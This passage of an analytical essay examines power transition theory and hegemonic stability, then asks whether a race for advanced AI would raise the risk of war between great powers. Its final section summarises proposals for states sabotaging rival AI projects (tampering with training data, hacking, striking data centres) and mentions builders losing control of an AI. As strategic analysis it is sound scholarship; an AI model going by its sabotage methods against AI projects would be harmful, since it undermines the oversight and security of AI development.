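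Lebow acknowledges that contemporaries saw things differently, regarding France as the leading power until 1815 and Britain after that. This is a serious problem for his criticism, because governments act on what they believe about power, and German leaders in 1900 saw Britain, not Russia, as the dominant naval power. The finding that wars often cause one power to overtake another probably depends less on how power is measured, since defeat damages an economy by any measure. But if Organski and Kugler were right that defeated countries recover within about twenty years, many of those changes were temporary.

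Lebow examined wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers and found that rising states seldom attack the leader. They want the leading states to accept them as equals, and attacking an important member of that group would make acceptance less likely. They prefer to attack weak states or once-great powers in decline, as when the United States fought Spain in 1898. Leading states usually respond by recognising the newcomer. In his view, most general wars began as attacks on a weaker country that spread further than the attacker intended.

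Lebow names two important exceptions, the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War, and says that France and Russia badly underestimated a rising opponent. Both are among the four wars in *The War Ledger* data. The other two are the world wars, the first of which Lebow counts as unintended escalation. He and Organski's school are therefore explaining much the same few events, but they disagree about what the governments wanted. Lebow's main answer is standing, meaning a country's honour and rank. This is plausible for imperial Germany, but he has to judge motives case by case, and security and standing are hard to separate when a government believes that losing face will invite attack.

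John Vasquez, a political scientist who studies how disputes become wars, argued that quarrels over land between neighbours, made worse by alliances and arms races, explain the outbreak of war better than changes in rank among the powers do. Both world wars in Europe began between neighbours, the first between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and the second with a German attack on Poland. Power transition theorists could answer that a shift in power helps explain why the great powers joined in, but that would explain how wars spread, whereas Organski claimed to explain why they start.

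David Kang and Xinru Ma object that the theory generalises from European history. They find that major changes of leadership in East Asia had mainly domestic causes. The Ming dynasty lost Beijing to Chinese rebels in 1644, and only then did the Manchus, who had already proclaimed the Qing dynasty further north, take the city and begin ruling China. In 1592 Japan invaded Korea and fought a much larger China that it was nowhere near overtaking. These cases show that large wars can begin without an overtaking and that leading powers can fall without a rising rival. They are less useful for judging what happens when an outside rival does catch up, and the Mongol conquest of the Song dynasty in 1279 shows that East Asia's leading powers also fell to foreign armies.

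Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) attacks both Organski's theory and its popular version. Chan thought scholars drew the lines between satisfied and dissatisfied states, and between parity and dominance, arbitrarily and left too little room for leaders' choices. He also feared that talk of an inevitable clash could help bring one about. In a discussion of the book, *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), two defenders of the theory, Tadeusz Kugler and J. Patrick Rhamey, replied that Chan had ignored decades of newer research, including the work on political capacity. Rhamey conceded, however, that the school had not settled how to measure dissatisfaction, which is supposed to distinguish the five peaceful overtakings in the table from the five that came with war.

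### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, brought the idea to a much larger audience. In *Destined for War* (2017) he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He counted 12 that ended in war and called the pattern Thucydides's Trap. He did not think war between the United States and China was inevitable, though many readers took that message from the book. Lebow and Tompkins dispute even the name, saying that Thucydides wrote only that Sparta was under pressure to fight, and that "inevitable" comes from a nineteenth-century translation.

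Some of Allison's cases concern leadership of the world and others only one region, such as Japan's wars with China and Russia between 1894 and 1905. The most doubtful case is the United States and Japan in 1941. Lebow and Tompkins put Japan's GDP at one-eleventh of America's, and the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates put it closer to a fifth, still far from parity. Japan attacked after an American oil embargo, hoping that Washington would leave it a free hand in Asia. The peaceful cases have similar problems. They include the Cold War, in which the Soviet Union never overtook the United States in output, and the growth of German influence in Europe since the 1990s, where the supposed rivals are allies.

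Removing the Japanese-American case barely changes the total, which becomes 11 out of 15. Cases missing from the list matter more, because historians remember rivalries that ended in war, and a peaceful overtaking is easy to miss. The United States overtook France and Russia in output during the nineteenth century, and China overtook Japan in 2010, without war between the countries involved. If Allison had missed eight peaceful cases like these, the share ending in war would fall from 75 to 50 percent. He could reply that France, Russia and Japan were not ruling powers at the time, but he would then need a definition of a ruling power that excludes them and still includes Japan's rivals in 1894.

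Organski and Kugler's table is better evidence than Allison's list, because it at least applies one measure of power to a defined set of states. Its 50 percent rate of war for overtakings is based on only ten observations.

### Why Britain let the United States pass

The most important peaceful case is when the United States overtook Britain. Britain gave way over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and in 1901 it dropped its claim to a share in any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a joint tribunal sided with the Americans over Alaska's border with Canada. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships.

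Power transition theorists explain this peaceful transition by saying that the United States traded with Britain and was largely satisfied with the order Britain led. But Americans demanded a good deal in those years and mostly got it, so their satisfaction may have resulted from British concessions. That reading better fits Powell's bargaining model, in which a declining state keeps the peace by letting its rival's share of the benefits grow as the rival becomes more powerful.

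Britain also had good reasons to concede. It could not easily have defended Canada, and Germany was building a fleet much closer to home. If Germany had made similar demands, it would have been asking for control of the seas around Britain itself. In *Safe Passage*, Kori Schake instead emphasises that the two countries began to see each other as alike, because by the 1890s Britain had given many more men the vote and the United States was acquiring an empire.

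*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of recent books on rising and declining powers, discusses Stacie Goddard's argument that what a rising state says about its aims helps determine whether other states resist it. Presidents before James Monroe had talked of overturning Britain's Atlantic order, but in the 1820s Monroe spoke of law and free trade while the United States went on expanding. The review questions why Britain believed him, since he sounded far more expansionist at home. Britain may have accepted his assurances because recession and mass protests left it in no position for a confrontation.

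Each of these explanations fits, but a single case cannot show which of them mattered. Britain faced a distant, culturally similar rival while a more dangerous one was growing nearby, and no other overtaking has combined those conditions.

### How declining powers behave

In *Twilight of the Titans*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent compared several declining powers, mostly European states between the 1870s and the 1920s. They found that such states often retrench, cutting their commitments and spending to recover strength. This counts against Gilpin's claim that states seldom give up commitments by choice. Preventive war was also less common than many theories imply. States retrenched more readily if they had not been the leading power and if allies could take over some of their burdens.

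*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* objects that none of the retrenching states feared for its survival at the time, except possibly Britain in 1908, which faced Germany. But Britain was hardly retrenching, since its naval budget rose every year from 1906 until the war. If the objection is right, the book shows that decline is often peaceful when no rival is threatening to take over, which is not the situation that worried Organski.

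In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, Joshua Shifrinson argues that a rising state will support a declining power that could help it against a third rival. If there are only two great powers, the declining one has no such use, so the rising state tries to weaken it, cautiously if it still has strong forces and much more harshly if it does not. His cases are Britain after 1945 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The review criticizes these cases on similar grounds, because nobody had much reason to fight a Britain that had plainly lost its position, and nuclear weapons ruled out an attack on the Soviet Union.

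The review applies both books to East Asia. The United States has long been the leading naval power there and has no other great power to help it, so the review predicts that it will find retrenchment difficult and that China will try to wear it down. The review also expected the region to drift towards China, and listed the Philippines among the countries that would not side with the United States. Events since then have gone partly the other way. The Philippines opened four more bases to American forces in 2023, and Japan has roughly doubled its defence budget as a share of GDP. If allies continue to arm, MacDonald and Parent's argument implies that the United States could reduce its own burden more safely than the review predicted.

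Geography may also help prevent war. The rivalry between China and the United States is mainly naval, and the review argues that war at sea tends to favour the defender and that defeat there means losing ships instead of land. This is reassuring about an attack on either country's territory, but less so about Taiwan, which is itself land that could be lost and lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

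### China and the danger of a peaking rival

Chan advised the United States to accommodate China by reducing its support for Taiwan and accepting Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas. He thought the evidence that China wanted to overturn the existing order was inconclusive, and that the United States under Trump was more revisionist than China. The bargaining models give some reason for caution. A concession is safest when it doesn't make the next demand much easier to enforce, and control of Taiwan would give the Chinese navy direct access to the Pacific.

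In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley argued that a rising state is most dangerous when its growth falters, and that most of this debate focuses on the wrong moment. Fast growth raises a government's ambitions and alarms its neighbours. When growth then slows for years, the government faces discontent at home and resistance abroad, and it may conclude that it has to take what it wants before its chances get worse. His examples include the United States, which annexed Hawaii and took the Philippines from Spain after the depression of the 1890s, and a struggling Japan, which conquered much of China in the 1930s.

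Beckley's argument resembles the logic of preventive war, except that the challenger is the one that expects to decline. It would explain why a state might attack a leader it had not yet overtaken. But slow growth doesn't always lead to aggression. Japan remained peaceful after its long boom ended in about 1990, perhaps because it relied on American protection and could still sell its goods abroad. Germany in 1914 is an uncertain case for Beckley. Its leaders did fear that their position would weaken, but mainly because Russia was growing quickly, and the German economy was still doing well.

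China has many of the features Beckley describes. Its official growth rate fell from above 10 percent in 2010 to about half that by 2025, and its population is shrinking. Beckley and Hal Brands, his co-author on *Danger Zone* (2022), expected the risk of war to be greatest in the 2020s. China has put more military pressure on Taiwan in these years, but it has not attacked. In a trade dispute in 2025, China and the United States each restricted goods the other needed, including American computer chips and Chinese rare earths. Both governments found that they could hurt each other badly, and in October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce.

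China's GDP has fallen relative to America's since 2021, measured at market exchange rates. This should have lowered the risk of war if the danger lies in overtaking, as Organski's theory holds, but raised it if Beckley is right. On Beckley's theory, the risk would fall only once Chinese leaders stopped believing that force could reverse the decline.

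## Whether a world with one leading power has fewer wars

To find out whether a leading power reduces war in general, researchers have to compare periods instead of pairs of states. They ask whether wars are rarer or smaller when one state or a few states hold most of the power. The main difficulty is that there are only one or two hegemons to study. The United States since 1945 is the clearest case. The other is Britain in the century after 1815, though some historians doubt that it was a hegemon.

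### Concentrated power in two centuries

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey carried out the first major test in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972). They reasoned that both schools expect governments to be less certain who would win a war when power is evenly spread. Balance-of-power theorists think this uncertainty makes governments careful, while preponderance theorists think it makes them more willing to risk war.

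They measured how unequally the major powers shared their capabilities at roughly five-year intervals between 1820 and 1965. For n major powers whose shares (s) add up to 1, their index of concentration is:

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything. The study compared it with the number of nation-months of war in the following years. One major power at war for one month adds one nation-month, so a 50-month war among five powers adds 250, while ten two-month wars between two powers add only 40.

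In the nineteenth century, there was more war when power was more concentrated, as balance-of-power theorists would expect. The relationship reversed in the twentieth century. The twentieth-century result depends heavily on the two world wars, because they account for most of the nation-months of war and both began when power was unusually evenly spread.

The index also can't distinguish one leader from two. CON is 0.5 if one of five powers has 60 percent of the total and the others have 10 percent each. It is also 0.5 if two powers have about 44.5 percent each and the other three have 3.7 percent each. The high readings after 1945 came from a world with two superpowers, so the study is weak evidence about a world with one leading power.

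Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* uses the same data for 1815 to 1965 but separates the number of wars from their size. It treats power as concentrated when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities, and as dispersed when they held less. Power was dispersed 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the major powers' interstate wars began in those years, so wars were no rarer when power was concentrated. But three-quarters of the wars that began when power was dispersed were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began when it was concentrated were small. The difference shrank when Wayman moved the dividing lines.

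Wayman's explanation is that a very strong state is secure enough to lose an ally, so it doesn't have to follow a reckless one into war. Germany in 1914 was surrounded by enemies and felt it had to support Austria-Hungary. This reasoning should apply even more to a single leader, but his data contain no period with only one great power.

Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, counted how often wars began and found an inverted U, with wars most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both extremes. Neither school predicts this, since each expects war to become either steadily more or steadily less frequent as concentration rises. The curve does not easily explain why Singer and his colleagues got opposite results in the two centuries. It could if one century lay on the rising side and the other on the falling side, but by Wayman's figures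 the twentieth century included both very low and very high concentration. The studies also measure different things, because a world war counts as one outbreak in Mansfield's data but as hundreds of nation-months in Singer's.

Lee Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, reviewed almost four decades of work with the index. They found inconsistent results but did not blame the index itself, and they thought most of the arguments linking concentration to war were implausible or illogical.

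### British leadership from 1815 to 1939

In *British Hegemony and Major Power War, 1815–1939* (1990), Kim Spiezio tested Gilpin's theory on a single leading power, Britain. Spiezio found that war among the major powers was generally less common when Britain's relative capabilities were greater. Lesser disputes between major powers followed a similar pattern by some measures, but their timing did not match the phases of rise and decline in Gilpin's theory.

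The dates of the wars make it doubtful that British strength caused peace. European great powers fought one another in the Crimea from 1854, in Italy in 1859, and in the German wars of 1866 and 1870. Britain was the leading industrial power throughout those years and itself fought in the Crimea. The same powers then avoided war with one another in Europe for 43 years, while Germany and the United States caught up with Britain. Any measure of British strength that was high in the nineteenth century and low by 1914 will correlate with peace because the world wars came later, whatever caused them.

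British strength was also mainly naval, so it could not stop Prussian armies from reaching Paris. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, used the difference between sea power and land power to suggest that both schools might be right. Balance-of-power theorists usually think about armies in Europe, while theorists of hegemony usually think about trade, finance and sea power. Europe may have been safest when its armies were balanced, and the wider world safest with one leading naval and commercial power.

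Levy thought the most dangerous combination was a weakening global leader and a state growing dominant on the European continent. The wars of Louis XIV followed the decline of Dutch commercial supremacy, and the world wars followed Britain's decline. His argument fits several large wars, but it adds a second condition to explain very few cases.

Other explanations of the nineteenth-century peace don't involve a leading power. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) links the frequency of war to whether military conditions favour attack or defence. The great powers also met in congresses after 1815 to settle disputes, and their governments feared that another general war would bring revolution.

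### Rival orders

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller studied international orders in *Only the Dead* (2019). He divided the number of times states used force by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, because the number of independent states had grown from fewer than 50 in 1870 to more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. This increased the number of possible pairs more than tenfold, so wars could become more frequent even if every pair became more peaceful.

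By this measure he found no long decline in conflict over the past two centuries. The Cold War was a violent period, and the rate of conflict fell sharply when it ended. He also found no sign that wars were becoming less deadly.

Braumoeller thought that international orders explained much of the variation in conflict. States within the same order fought each other less, but rival orders brought their members into conflict. The American order after 1945 could therefore help keep peace between France and West Germany while its competition with the Soviet order made wars in Asia and Africa more likely or more destructive. On this account, conflict fell after 1989 at least as much because a rival order disappeared as because the remaining leader was strong. A leader that provokes other states into building a new order could lose much of that benefit.

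### Wars between states since 1945

The Correlates of War list of interstate wars allows a rough comparison between the Cold War and the years when American dominance was greatest. The list counts the fighting in Laos and Cambodia separately from the Vietnam War, so it includes more American wars before 1990 than Monteiro's count does.

| | 1946–1989 | 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars begun | 29 | 9 |
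| Per year | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Without American forces | 25 | 5 |
| Per year | 0.57 | 0.28 |

If the rate of war had not changed after 1989, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of nine wars or fewer in those 18 years, so the fall in the total could easily be luck. The fall in wars without American forces is harder to attribute to luck, because at the Cold War rate the chance of five or fewer would be about 6 percent.

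The record after the Cold War partly supports both sides of the dispute between Wohlforth and Monteiro. Other states fought each other about half as often, while the United States entered wars more often. But the Soviet collapse also ended superpower support for many local rivals, which could have reduced their wars even if the United States had withdrawn from the world.

### What the Uppsala data add

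Most recent wars are civil wars, which a list of interstate wars leaves out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records every armed conflict that involves at least one government and causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It recorded about 50 such conflicts in the early 1990s, just over 30 in the early 2000s and about 50 again by 2015. In 2024 it recorded 61, the most since its series began in 1946. Eleven of them had at least 1,000 battle deaths.

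Battle deaths have fluctuated more. They were below 20,000 a year in the mid-2000s, rose to about 100,000 in 2014 during the Syrian civil war, and passed 200,000 in 2022, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses the Uppsala data, estimated about 129,000 battle deaths in 2024, including about 76,000 in Ukraine.

Relative to population, even 2022 was less deadly than the early Cold War. That year's 200,000 war deaths, in a world of 8 billion people, come to 2.5 per 100,000. The Korean War killed about 1.25 million people in battle over three years, when the world had about 2.5 billion people. That is roughly 16 per 100,000 each year.

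Foreign troops have also become much more common in civil wars. UCDP calls a civil conflict internationalised if another government sends troops to fight in it. Few civil conflicts were internationalised in 1990, but about 40 percent were in 2015. In Syria, American, Russian, Turkish and Iranian forces supported different sides, and in 2018 American aircraft killed Russian mercenaries who were attacking a position held by American troops and their local allies. Counts of interstate wars would exclude most of this fighting.

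Wars between states have become more frequent too. In 2025, besides the war in Ukraine, India and Pakistan fought for four days in May, Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June, and Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in July.

Conflict fell while the American lead was largest and rose as it shrank, which a defender of American dominance could cite as evidence, but the dates fit only loosely. Much of the increase came around 2014 and 2015, when Islamic State and its affiliates spread across several countries and the United States was still far stronger than any rival. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 had helped Islamic State's forerunner grow, so the leading power's own war contributed to later wars in which it was only one participant.

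### Why the great powers have not fought

Great powers fought each other about once a decade on average over the past five centuries, although such wars had been getting rarer and deadlier, according to Levy. He called the period since 1945 the longest peace among them in 500 years. It may be partly luck. European great powers fought six wars against one another between 1815 and 1945. At that rate, the chance of none in the next 80 years would be:

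e^(−80 × 6/130) ≈ 0.025

That is only 2.5 percent, but the calculation assumes that each year carries the same risk, and the earlier wars came in clusters separated by long gaps. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) examined all interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 and found that the postwar lull in large wars would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from a temporary one.

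If the peace does need an explanation, American unipolarity can't account for its first 45 years, when the Soviet Union was also a superpower. Organski's school can point to the larger American economy then, but nuclear weapons explain those years at least as well, and they also explain why both superpowers were so careful in their crises. However, the United States and Russia had never fought each other in the 150 years before 1945 either, when neither had nuclear weapons, so their peace may have needed less explaining than a similar peace between France and Germany.

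Democracy and trade do not explain the Cold War peace well, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy and traded little with the United States. They are better explanations for western Europe and Japan, but even there the effect of trade is hard to separate from that of American leadership. Levy notes that if a leading power kept markets open and also prevented wars, trade would look like the cause of peace.

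In *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, Gartzke (2023) proposes that economic development changes what states fight over. A rich country gains little from seizing farmland or mines, since it can buy what they produce, and occupying a foreign population takes a lot of expensive labour. It still has reasons to fight over how other governments behave, and the means to do so far from home. Using three datasets, he finds that battle deaths fall with development, both for developed countries and for their opponents.

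This would explain why the United States has fought governments in Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan without trying to annex them, and it doesn't require a unipolar world. It explains less convincingly why wars start. Gartzke reports that older studies found no significant relationship between income per head and whether states fight, although he argues that this is because richer states fight fewer wars over territory but more over policy. He regards Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a throwback, but it also shows that a government can want land for reasons other than profit.

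Others credit a norm against conquest. No member of the United Nations has permanently disappeared through conquest, and most governments refused to recognise Russia's annexations in Ukraine. But the political scientist Dan Altman found that states kept seizing small pieces of territory after 1945, often hoping to avoid a full war. The norm is also hard to separate from the leading power that enforced it. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition forced it out.

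### Fettweis and the defenders of American leadership

The publisher's summary of *Parity and War*, a 1996 collection edited by Kugler and Lemke, claimed that effective American guidance could ensure peace. The political scientist Christopher Fettweis disputed this kind of claim in *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* (2017). He argued that if American leadership caused the decline in war after 1989, peace should have risen and fallen with the amount of leadership.

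The record doesn't show that American military dominance reduces war. The United States cut its military spending by roughly a quarter in real terms during the 1990s, and the number of conflicts worldwide fell. It raised spending steeply after 2001 without a matching decline in conflict. Conflict also declined in regions where the United States had few troops and little interest, including parts of Africa. Fettweis thought that Americans tend to overestimate their country's influence on others, and that changing ideas about war better explained the decline.

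In *America Abroad* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth defended American leadership, arguing that alliances and troops abroad deter attacks on America's partners, restrain those partners from starting wars, and give them less reason to build nuclear weapons. On this view, total military spending is a poor measure of leadership. Even after the cuts of the 1990s, the United States kept about 100,000 troops in Europe and a similar number in East Asia, and no other state could match its forces.

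South Korea offers some evidence for their argument. After President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971, the South Korean government began a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it gave up under American pressure a few years later. Russia has also attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which had no American defence guarantee, but has not attacked any member of NATO. Deterrence would produce that pattern, though Waltz could answer that NATO's expansion gave Russia a motive to attack.

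Fettweis's objection is much stronger against the claim that American power pacified the whole world than against the claim that American guarantees help keep the peace in the places they cover. Brooks and Wohlforth have good reasons to expect peace among allies and in front-line regions, but those reasons can't explain why civil wars ended in countries that the United States mostly ignored.

### The evidence that is missing

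Older history offers few additional cases. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* recounts how Modelski extends the list of leading powers back to 1500 by including Portugal and the Netherlands and counting Britain twice. His leaders dominated ocean trade and long-distance naval power, a different kind of leadership from America's after 1945. Portugal was so small that Spain absorbed it in 1580.

He also dates each leader's rise from a global war. The peace that follows may come from exhaustion, ruined treasuries and the defeat of the most aggressive state, all of which would reduce war for a while even without a leader. American unipolarity after 1991 avoids this problem because no general war preceded it, but it is a single case, and several other possible causes of peace changed at about the same time.

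Better evidence would come from situations in which one possible cause changes and the others stay the same.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Why the evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Wars increase in a region after the United States ends its guarantees there | It has reduced its forces in places but never fully withdrawn from a region it protected |
| Nuclear weapons | Great powers without them fight while nuclear powers do not | Every great power since the 1960s that could fight the United States has had them |
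| Democracy or trade | Peace lasts among rich democracies after American protection ends | Most rich democracies are still American allies |
| A norm against conquest | States go on opposing annexation when the leader stops enforcing the norm | The United States organised the largest military response to an annexation |

The Philippines is a partial test of the first explanation. American forces left their large bases there in 1992, and by early 1995 China had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. But no war followed, and the withdrawal only reduced American protection, because the defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines remained in force.

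## Whether a race for AI dominance would raise the risk of war

Rising powers have mostly taken decades to overtake their rivals, because economies and armies grow slowly. Some researchers and officials think advanced AI could shift power much faster. They are mainly concerned with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence*, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

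The most extreme form of AI dominance would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead that would let one state get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that AI could provide one. But a race for such a lead could cause a war even if no state won the race, or if the winner would have kept the peace afterwards.

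### Three ways a race could go

The leader might pull away. In the earlier growth example, a challenger with half the leader's economy drew level after 18 years. Suppose AI raises the leader's growth from 2 percent a year to 10 while the challenger still grows by 6. After ten years, the ratio of the challenger's economy to the leader's would be:

0.5 × (1.06 / 1.10)^10 ≈ 0.35

Without the AI boost, the challenger would have reached about 73 percent of the leader's GDP by then. With the boost, Organski's theory predicts calm, because the challenger is moving away from parity. But a state with 35 percent of the leader's GDP is still above the median for great powers in Lind's data. It could fight a major war, and its government would know its position was getting worse.

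No large, rich economy has sustained growth of 10 percent for a decade. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the sceptics' point that even brilliant inventions must be procured and produced before they change much.

AI might instead speed up the challenger's growth. If the challenger grew 15 percent a year and the leader stayed at 2 percent, the challenger would catch up in about six years. It would go from 80 to 120 percent of the leader's size in less than three and a half years, compared with more than ten in the original example. Organski would expect a shorter period of danger, but Powell would worry more about such a fast shift.

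Or the two might stay close, with neither government sure who was ahead. The theories disagree most clearly about this case.

| | Power transition theory | Balance-of-power realism | Bargaining theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pulls away | Calm, because the challenger falls further from parity | Other states fear the leader and try to balance against it | The challenger may attack before it falls too far behind |
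| The challenger jumps ahead | Dangerous if the challenger is dissatisfied | Other states fear the challenger instead | The old leader may attack before it loses its advantage |
| They stay close and can't tell who leads | Dangerous if the challenger is dissatisfied | Fairly safe, because neither can expect an easy victory | Bluffing and misjudged strength may cause war, but neither side has a clear reason for preventive war |

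### Which shifts would make an attack worthwhile

Powell's model predicts preventive war only if the coming shift in power is large, fast and foreseen. Faster economic growth alone may not produce such a shift. In the case where the leader pulls away, the challenger's share of the two states' combined output falls modestly, from 33 to 26 percent over ten years. A military breakthrough could shift power much more.

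The table uses invented numbers to apply Powell's reasoning to three things that AI might give the leader. The present is worth 1 unit and the future 19, a war today would do 3 units of damage to each side, and the challenger has a one-in-three chance of winning it. Attacking now is therefore worth 20/3 − 3, or about 3.7 units, to the challenger.

| What AI gives the leader | Challenger's chance of winning later | Leader's cost of war later | Most that peace can offer the challenger | Does the challenger attack? |
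|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 26% | 3 | 8.9 | No |
| Overwhelming conventional forces | 2% | 3 | 4.4 | No |
| Overwhelming conventional forces and a way to disarm the challenger's nuclear weapons | 2% | 0 | 1.4 | Yes |

A leader with overwhelming conventional forces would almost certainly win a later war, but the challenger could still do terrible damage with nuclear weapons, so the leader would have a reason to leave the challenger a tolerable share of the benefits. That reason would disappear if the leader could also disarm the challenger. In this example, the risk of preventive war depends on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

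### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent. They suggest that it could help find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could cripple a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact.

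*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how AGI would affect the risk of war. One contributor, the bargaining theorist James Fearon, argues that AGI would neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, using methods it could not have tested in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even a vastly richer state with much better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

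The testing problem is a strong argument, because a government that trusted an untried first strike would be risking its own cities. Fearon is less convincing about superintelligence. He asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. In the example above, a challenger that knows the leading state will gain overwhelming conventional forces would do better to attack if it sees more than about a 24 percent chance of losing its deterrent too.

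A private company's progress may also alarm a government. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Sabotage instead of war

Hendrycks and colleagues think a threatened state would have options short of war. It could start by spying on a rival's AI project, then persuade or blackmail insiders into tampering with the training data, or hack the project so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the building or threaten unrelated targets.

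*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will refrain from trying to monopolise superintelligence because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A rival would have reason to intervene whether it expected the project to succeed or its builders to lose control of the AI. Putting data centres underground would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

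If both sides know that sabotage is reliable, it could prevent the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

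The lack of an obvious threshold matters because AI may improve in many small steps, none of which would justify an attack in Powell's model. The threat of sabotage may therefore be least credible when progress is gradual. It may be more credible during a sudden burst, but then the rival would have little time to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so secret sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. But the victim might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. These measures could reduce the risk, but they require a good deal of cooperation between rivals preparing to attack each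 other's data centres.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Patell and Guest say estimates of the risk vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and a team led by RAND's Zachary Burdette near the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would push a state to attack, either to secure the gains from AGI or to deny them to a rival.

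Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Citing Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

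Past cases also suggest that states consider preventive attacks on major powers much more often than they launch them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. It did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

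In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was already fighting, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war to stop an AI project.

A race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This could happen even if neither government chose to launch a preventive attack on the other's data centres.

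### When nobody can tell who is ahead

Governments can roughly count missiles and aircraft, but AI is much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong about what the systems can do. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's military networks before a crisis, so the victim would not know how weak it had become. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win, the situation that worried Blainey. AI could make such mistakes worse by flooding leaders with information when they have little time to decide.

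Under this kind of uncertainty, a government that fails to notice it is falling behind has no reason to launch a preventive attack, but it may stumble into a war because it overestimates itself. Better information would reduce the risk of war through overconfidence but might make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI raised this dilemma when discussing a later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter, the study's findings suggest that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to policymakers could itself be risky.

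Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are uncertain about one another's AI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that speed is dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on rivals being open while they race, but each has strong reasons to hide what it knows. Without that openness, a fast race would shift power rapidly while leaving states poorly informed about the shift.

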